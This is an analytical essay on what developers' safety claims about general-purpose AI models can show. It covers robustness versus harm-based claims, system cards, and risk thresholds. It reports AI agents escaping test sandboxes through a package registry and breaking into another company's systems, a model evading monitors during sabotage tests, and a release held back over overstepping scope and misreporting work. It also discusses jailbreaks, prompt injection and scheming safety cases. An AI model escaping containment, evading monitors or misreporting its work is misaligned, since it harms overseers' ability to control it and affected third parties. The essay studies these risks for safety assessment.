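# Whether a general-purpose AI model can be called safe enough for wide release, and what developers' claims can show

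## What developers release and what they say about it

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task, most of which its developer has not listed in advance. The same model may draft a letter to a landlord, find a flaw in a web browser and finish a calculation that physicists gave up on. Much of the difficulty in calling such a model safe comes from the fact that nobody can test it on everything people will try, whereas the maker of a chess program only has to test it on chess.

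Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release general-purpose AI models to the public and publish statements about the models' safety with each release. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each user had one conversation a week, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would occur 1,200 times a week.

### The model and the system around it

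A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. People rarely use the weights alone. The developer adds written instructions, tools such as a web browser or a command line, filters that check inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who has access. The system is the model plus everything it runs with. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm. Some safeguards change the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, while others, such as filters and account checks, are part of the system around it.

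Anthropic sells one underlying model as two systems, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers (programs trained to recognise a kind of content) block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as writing code that exploits a flaw. A different Anthropic model answers the blocked requests. A finding that Fable is safe enough for everyone therefore does not show that Mythos is, even though they have the same weights.

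Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. A user who sees fewer refusals cannot tell whether the filter has become more accurate or more lenient.

Test results need the same care, since developers often test a model without the safeguards that surround it in the product. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI left out its production classifiers when it attacked the model to see whether it would give harmful help. When OpenAI tested the model's behaviour towards users under 18, it kept the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are reasonable, but a low score on the bare model may understate the safety of the whole product, and a high score on the protected product is little evidence of what happens if someone gets past the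 protections.

### What counts as wide release

The most familiar form of release is a chat product, where a person types and the model replies. Developers also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. A third form is the agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files or filling in web forms. OpenAI released its November 2026 models in all three forms at once, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers a workplace version of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API.

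The form of release affects which safeguards can work. OpenAI monitors its Astra models for unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops. Developers can also add new forms after launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

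When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring do not apply to these copies, and the developer cannot recall them. The developer therefore cannot rely on monitoring to support a claim that the model is safe.

Some releases are deliberately narrow. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. A developer that knows its customers can defend much stronger safety claims than one that releases a model to everyone.

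### One release from training to monitoring

GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because OpenAI documented its release at length in the system card and in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the launch.

**Training.** OpenAI first trained Astra on broad, filtered data. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Models of this kind produce written reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring, after agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra had no part in the incident.

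OpenAI staff could use Astra as a coding agent before the public could. Before giving them access, OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether it acts as its developer intends. OpenAI also restricted its use for an initial period and ran monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. A model that can attack computer systems is a hazard inside the company too, so some safety questions arise before any release.

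**Dangerous-capability tests** measure how much harm a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws were already public, so they may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra gained control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack in which opening a web page file in the browser led to commands running on the host computer.

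OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two cybersecurity capability thresholds in its safety framework. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. A finding that a model has reached a threshold depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Better tools or prompting may later bring out more, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

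**Behaviour tests.** To test what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, a developer needs a behaviour specification, a written account of what the model should and should not do. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In one Astra test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and left the surrounding security infrastructure exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, however, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limits, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

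**Safeguard tests.** In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, so that Astra could not pass just by having trained on the same model's attacks. The share of prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that successful ones fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

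**The internal decision.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. They have to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The developer makes the release decision, but outsiders may supply evidence for it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with assessors from four organisations.

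OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release. Outside use then began to provide evidence that no test could, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra has tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a job. OpenAI disclosed a weakness in this safeguard in the same card. Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to during certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI also kept revising the card. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly.

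These stages can overlap. A new round of red-teaming was still under way on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer writes before it knows what a particular model will be like. It names the severe harms the company will look for, sets capability thresholds, and commits the company to apply safeguards or stop when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

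These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach. It explained in May that it had added the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Severe harms under the newer framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The framework also bars deployment while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but this leaves open how to set the acceptance criterion, the level or kind of risk below which a release may go ahead.

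A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and the developer's conclusions about safety. It usually covers dangerous capabilities, behaviour, resistance to attack and the safeguards chosen. System cards also include unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared.

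A risk report starts from the danger and may cover several models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes ways misaligned models could cause catastrophe, argues in numbered claims that the risk is low, and discusses how that argument might fail. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The card for Opus 5.5, published in September, takes its conclusion about catastrophic misalignment from the August report, so readers have to go to that report for the reasoning.

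### Two kinds of sentence

OpenAI stated in one post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, and that Astra "refuses 91.5% of requests" in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first statement is a general safety claim, meaning a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second is a measurement that could support a robustness claim, meaning a claim that a model keeps to its specification across a stated range of conditions.

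To show that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, OpenAI needs a fair set of attacks, a rule for what counts as a refusal, and an honest count. Estimating how much harm could come from the other 8.5% requires different evidence: whether the other safeguards would have caught those requests, who is likely to send such requests, how often an attacker can try again, and what a successful attacker could do with the answer.

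Anthropic's risk estimates have not fallen as its models' test results have improved. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Despite Mythos 5.2's lower escape rate, Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

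## Being safe and behaving as intended are different claims

Anthropic's models escaped their sandbox less and less often, but the company's estimate of the risk did not fall in proportion. These two facts are consistent because a robustness claim is about whether a model breaks rules, while a general safety claim is about whether it causes harm.

### The two claims in full

A robustness claim needs a specification S, which divides everything the system might do into allowed and forbidden. It needs a set of conditions D, meaning the kinds of input the claim covers and how common each kind is. It also needs a bound, ε, on how often the system may break the rules. The claim is then:

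> Pr(the system violates S on x) ≤ ε, for an input x drawn at random from D

If ε is 0.001, the system breaks its specification on at most one in a thousand inputs from D. The claim means very little unless D is specified, because a model that is reliable on polite questions in English may be unreliable on long arguments in Welsh.

An "input" can be a single message or a whole task, and the choice matters a lot for agents. If an agent breaks a rule on 0.1% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it will break a rule at least once in about 9.5% of 100-step tasks.

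This version of the claim is an average over D. It can be true of a model that misbehaves every single time it sees a certain phrase, as long as people hardly ever type that phrase by accident. An attacker will go looking for the phrase. As ekr (2026) points out in a working draft on AI security policy, models can cause serious damage with nobody attacking them, and anyone who can feed a model input can set off the misbehaviour on purpose. The hostile version of the claim therefore replaces the average with the worst case an attacker can find:

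> Pr(attack a makes the system violate S) ≤ ε, for every attack a that costs at most B

B is the attacker's effort, which could be a number of attempts, a sum of money or a month of an expert's time. It should also cover what the attacker has access to, such as a copy of the weights. A claim with no B is almost certainly false, since nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk. A claim that holds against a hobbyist working for an afternoon does not show that the model is safe against a government working for a year.

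A general safety claim is about harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the standard terms of safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and engineers assess its risk by combining how likely it is with how bad it would be. One way to write the claim is:

> the sum of Pr(h) × severity(h), over every harm h that could follow from the release, is at most c

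Here c is the acceptance criterion. Nobody can fill in this sum for a product with a billion users, but it shows which facts matter. The probabilities depend on who uses the system, what tools it has, which other safeguards would catch a mistake, and how many people use it. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that safety depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The report contrasts a robot spilling water in a laboratory with one spilling it in the home of someone who needs care, and one bad driver with a whole fleet of cars making the same bad decision.

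The risk a release adds, called its marginal risk, also depends on what people could do without the model. If a fraudster can get equally good help from an older model or a search engine, the new release adds little risk, however often fraudsters use it.

None of this appears in ε, which also counts every violation equally. Two models could each break their specifications once in 10,000 inputs, one by using bullet points when told not to and the other by giving working instructions for a nerve agent.

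### Why neither claim implies the other

A system can pass on one claim and fail on the other, in either direction.

| | Little harm in its setting | Serious harm in its setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to its specification** | A photo sorter that correctly labels pictures of hot dogs | A model that accurately predicts what patients will cost, in use to decide who is sickest; an assistant that answers only permitted questions, whose answers add up to an attack |
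| **Often breaks its specification** | A photo sorter that keeps mistaking bratwurst for hot dogs | An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems |

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example, a US healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients. It used each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that they had introduced it by choosing cost as the target.

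Khlaaf thinks AI developers often make this mistake on a larger scale. She treats "alignment", which means getting a system to act on human values and intentions, as a kind of system requirement. Safety engineers separately ask what harm could follow even if the system meets its requirements. She gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by swerving in front of a lorry. The corresponding safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

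A system can also be safe when its model does not behave as intended. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Neither output will injure anyone, however well or badly the model works. The system's safety comes entirely from the engineer's decision to limit its outputs.

That argument works only if the limits are real. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be confined to a sandbox. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) traces the gap to the package registry, a server from which the agents could fetch software. The testers treated the registry only as a source of downloads, but an agent could also make it send requests to other machines. A mathematical proof of the sandbox's security would have been valid under the testers' assumption, and the agents would still have got out. So even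 a robustness claim with ε at zero can leave people exposed if its description of the system is wrong.

Requests that are harmless individually but harmful in combination are a harder problem, because there may be nothing wrong with the specification, the model or the description of the system.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model is not given, so a model could avoid writing every possible phishing email only by refusing to write emails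 at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples in which the model lacks the information it would need to make the right decision. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and grow cells without killing them, and most of the questions they would ask are about ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a safety question makes sense only once somebody has specified a context, and that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong outside the model.

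A developer might try to merge the two claims by writing "do not contribute to harm" into the specification, but then nobody could tell from the output alone whether the model had complied. They would have to follow the email to its recipient and look at the attachment. If the specification instead forbids only what looks harmful, it allows the phishing email. A developer therefore cannot write a specification that covers all harm and can also be checked from the output for much misuse.

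The essay allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them, and the same goes for memorised copyrighted text. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell who has consented, but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a reasonable trade-off. This concession seems to me to matter more than they acknowledge, because it turns the argument into one about trade-offs. A model can prevent a kind of misuse without knowing the context if the developer is willing to have it refuse innocent requests as well.

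Anthropic now accepts that Fable's classifiers block harmless biology research as well as harmful research. An organisation that applies for Mythos supplies the context the model lacks, which fits the essay's reasoning.

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, published in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to work out which. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either.

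The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe addresses where to put a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor, who say training and testing models is still useful, mostly address where a safety question can be answered. Better brakes make a car safer on every road, but nobody can tell from the brakes alone whether a particular journey will be safe.

O'Keefe's point is strongest where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said that their argument applied less strongly to accidents. Since then, models have become able to do much more by themselves. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. In response, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should consider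 the risk of losing control of such a model, as well as misuse. A model that tends to break out of sandboxes has that tendency for every customer, so it is better to train the tendency out once than to ask each customer to build a stronger sandbox. A model that cannot write a working attack under any conditions is also safe in that one respect wherever it is used.

Facts about the model can provide much of the support for a safety argument, and for a few harms they may provide nearly all of it. But a general safety claim covers every harm from a release, so supporting it also requires facts about the release.

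### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers in older industries would find it odd to ask whether a component is safe without asking what it is for. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call these engineers' approach "downstream" safety. It starts from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work back to the faults that could cause it, perhaps a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. A humanoid robot needs different controls in different places. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before approaching it.

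AI developers mostly do "upstream" safety work. They test what a model can do, attack it, retrain it and add filters, largely without reference to any one use. Car engineers have a similar concept, the "safety element out of context", which is a part they analyse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such a part, a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering all these layouts was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model presents the same problem, but it has far more possible uses and there is no complete list of them.

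McDermid and colleagues also point out that downstream engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas attackers in published tests have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They note that how serious this is depends on the context, and some invented figures show why. Suppose 20% of jailbreak attempts succeed, one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt, and one success in 100 gives the attacker something useful that they could not have found elsewhere. Harm then follows from 20 conversations in every billion. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on whether the harm is a stolen password or an epidemic. A determined attacker who keeps trying would raise the rate.

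The paper proposes, speculatively, that upstream results could feed into downstream analysis. Upstream testers could describe general ways in which models go wrong, and engineers could then ask what each would mean in their own setting. For example, a model may do worse in conditions unlike its training data, so an engineer would ask whether a car trained on French roads might plan a dangerous path in Germany, where some signs differ. This approach needs a downstream engineer. A company that builds a voyage planner for ships has engineers and a shipping regulator, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to mix two cleaning products has neither. Wide release involves an enormous amount of this direct use, and the paper suggests that national AI regulators concentrate on it.

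### What replaces a defined operating environment

Safety engineers describe an automated system's setting with an operational design domain, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines as the conditions under which the system is meant to function safely. For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in clear weather. The domain limits a safety argument in the same way that D limits a robustness claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats the guarantees that depend on the domain as void once an agent operates outside it. How to provide guarantees when real conditions drift from the certified ones remains an open problem.

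Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they have too many applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. She proposes assessing the risk of each intended use, recording the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise and the assets at stake. A hospital buying one tool could do this. The developer of a chatbot could do it for common uses, such as medical questions, but not for all the uses people will invent after the launch.

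In practice, developers and regulators start from the worst harms a model could cause and work back to their possible causes, rather than listing the conditions in which it may be used, as a car maker does with roads. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and consider a model's tendencies and what its setup allows it to do as well as its capabilities. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but it includes a principle of contextual risk assessment, so assessing the model alone is evidently not enough under the code.

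A list of harms is a reasonable substitute when the harms are few and catastrophic, but a much weaker one for ordinary harms, which are numerous and depend on small details of people's lives. Ruling out the four listed risks is valuable, but it does not show that the product is safe for a lonely teenager or a small business doing its accounts.

Developers can also narrow the conditions themselves by checking customers, limiting tools or adding protections for children. They can at least say exactly what they have assessed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what the assured system includes, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope and how the system may change while the claim applies. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp's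 claim covers the model together with RobotCorp's surrounding software and permissions, and explicitly excludes the model as Google supplies it.

A reader cannot judge whether a system is safe without knowing what the system is, but developers can easily fail to specify it. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "the model" included memory, tools and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not fully specify which teams would use the model or for what.

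### Published weights and new tools

Suppose a developer has good evidence for both claims and then publishes the weights. The ordinary robustness claim now holds only for people who run the same weights with the same instructions on the same kinds of input, and they should see the same rate of violations. But many people will change the instructions, and some will train the model further. Further training produces a different model, which the developer's claims don't cover, and someone who downloads it from a stranger may not know what it was trained to do.

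Releasing the weights weakens the hostile version of the claim more, because an attacker who has them can try as many attacks as they like in private. Testing through a chat window gives little idea of what such an attacker could achieve, so the claim needs a much larger B and new tests to match.

For the general safety claim, the loss of monitoring matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a notable advantage of closed models, because an investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account together instead of judging each alone. Because the developer cannot recall released copies of the model, the claim also has to cover attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

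Publishing a model's weights can still be acceptable if the marginal risk is small, but an estimate of that risk holds only for a given model at a given date. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent. The first judgement is now a poor guide to new models, since two years later Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely.

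Giving a model new tools can undermine a claim about it even if its weights don't change. A model that misunderstands a request in a chat writes a useless paragraph, but with access to a computer it might delete a folder. The specification may not cover the new actions, and D now includes web pages and documents written by strangers, some of which contain hostile instructions.

Evidence that a system is safe in one configuration may not apply to another, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the new airliner. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

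*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that companies building on someone else's model cannot freeze the configuration they assessed, because the supplier may update the model outside their control. Changes to prompts or to the documents a model can retrieve may also alter the risk. Repeating every test after every edit would be impractical, but a developer can say in advance which changes its claim allows for. OpenAI responded appropriately to a larger change when it added an appendix on "dots", giving a new form of the same model its own account.

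### The evidence each claim would need

Tests of the finished system are suitable evidence for a robustness claim, which concerns only what the system does, but they are not enough for a general safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases that rest on the developer finding no problems at deployment, and argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept such a case without evidence of careful decisions throughout development. The criticism is fair, because a final round of tests can only cover harms that somebody thought of.

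| Claim | What the developer must state | Evidence it would need | Changes that call for new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in ordinary use | The exact system, S, D, ε, and whether ε applies to a message, a step or a whole task | Tests on inputs that represent D, a reliable way to recognise violations, and checks that real use still resembles D | New kinds of user or task, new tools, further training, a revised specification |
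| Robustness against attack | All of the above, plus B: the attacker's time, money, skill and access | Attacks by capable people who adapt to the defences and spend at least B, with a full count of attempts | A new attack method, cheaper attacks, published weights, removal of a filter |
| General safety | The form of release, the harms in scope, the period, the acceptance criterion and the comparison with not releasing | Analysis of how each harm could arise, what the model can do, who might misuse it, how well the safeguards work together, how many people are exposed, how the developer made its design decisions, and what happens after release | Any of the changes above that affects a harm in scope, as well as growth in use, loss of monitoring, or a change in what people can do without the model |

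## How much risk counts as safe enough

A general safety claim needs a value for c, the acceptance criterion, and no test can determine that value. Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, an average of one death every ten years. Someone who expects the model to speed up cancer research may think the risk is well worth taking, while someone who never uses it and could die in the attack may find it outrageous. They agree on the size of the risk, so more testing would not settle whether it is acceptable.

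Engineers and regulators have argued for decades about how much risk is acceptable from cars, mines and reactors. AI developers now use much of the same terminology, but they have adopted few of the numerical risk limits.

### What people already put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that the risks society tolerates today show roughly what it finds acceptable, because it has adjusted to its older technologies by trial and error. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefit. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as the power supply. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

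A chatbot creates both voluntary and involuntary risks, in Starr's terms. Someone who asks it for medical advice has chosen to take a risk, but someone who catches a disease that a stranger engineered with its help has not. On Starr's figures, people would accept the second risk only if it were about 1,000 times smaller than the first for the same benefit, and the victim may not have benefited at all.

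Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) that Starr's method assumes that people want what exists. People may drive a dangerous car because nobody sells a safer one, or because nobody told them about the danger. The method also favours existing arrangements and ignores who gains and who gets hurt. Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore asked 76 members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants thought many of the 30 were currently too risky. They would tolerate more risk in return for more benefit, as Starr had found, but they also cared about whether a risk was familiar, whether they could control it and whether it might kill many people at once.

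The 76 people in Oregon cannot represent everyone who lives with a technology, but the objection to Starr does not depend on them. That objection is also stronger for AI than it was for cars. Society has had only a few years to adjust to chatbots, and their popularity does not show that anyone has consented to a risk of an epidemic, especially when experts cannot estimate that risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

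British law puts the burden on whoever creates the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway gave way. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

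In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set upper and lower limits for the ALARP rule. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between these limits. For an accident that kills 50 or more people at once, the regulator suggested an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also sets its threshold for severe harm at about 50 deaths in one incident, but it doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be.

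Under ALARP, a developer defending a release would have to list the precautions it left out and the burden each would have imposed, in addition to saying that the risk is low. Some of that burden would fall on users, as it does when Fable's classifiers block harmless biology research. But it is easiest to judge whether a burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce where an industry has settled on good practice, and AI developers are still working theirs out. ALARP also needs the upper limit on risk, because without it a company could justify an enormous risk by showing that the burden of reducing it would be even greater.

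### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators want any failure that would be catastrophic for a large passenger aircraft to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this number from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or about one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million rate equally among them.

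Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, the risk of accidental death that a nuclear plant adds for people living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of the risk Americans already face. The same 0.1% limit applies to the risk of dying of cancer. Engineers also work to a target of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or at most about one a century across 100 reactors.

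Someone had to choose the 0.1%, because reactor physics could not determine it. Engineers could then divide that allowance among pumps and valves whose failure rates they knew. An AI developer could choose a number just as easily, but it has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and attackers deliberately cause some of its product's failures.

### Comparisons with other tools, and with the benefits

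Developers can avoid choosing an absolute level of acceptable risk by considering only a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. This is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each of ten releases raises the existing danger by 10%, the danger ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Comparing a model with rival products has the same weakness, since each company can cite the others' risk to justify its own. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the gradual increase in risk but do not prevent it.

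A developer can also argue that a model's benefits justify its risks. Medicines regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a hay fever tablet, and a model that finds security flaws helps defenders fix them. But a cancer patient gets both the drug's benefits and its side effects, whereas the benefits of a general-purpose model go to its users and owners, and the worst harms could fall on other people. The company weighing the benefits against the risks also earns money from the release. The benefits still count, but these are reasons for someone outside the company to check its assessment.

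### The case for and against a number

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether AI companies should have numerical targets. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

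The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled, because they set the limit on the harm that makes people worry about a model's abilities. With a common scale, a company can also compare biological and cyber dangers and focus its effort where it prevents more harm. A threshold written down before a model exists is also harder to relax when the launch date is close.

The main argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Suppose a company will accept an added risk of one successful biological attack in 10,000 years, and its analysts believe that 100 groups a year make a serious attempt. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in a million. No trial with volunteers could detect such a small change. If 1,000 groups a year actually make an attempt, the company may have accepted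 ten times the risk it intended, and no test of the model will reveal the mistake. A company that wants to release a model can also choose an estimate that puts the risk below its limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to put their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies could use risk estimates more directly if the estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. This seems right, because many of the people exposed to the risk have no dealings with the company.

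The compromise depends on companies first saying how much risk they accept. If a company hasn't, nobody can tell whether its capability thresholds are set at the right level.

### The wording of the criteria

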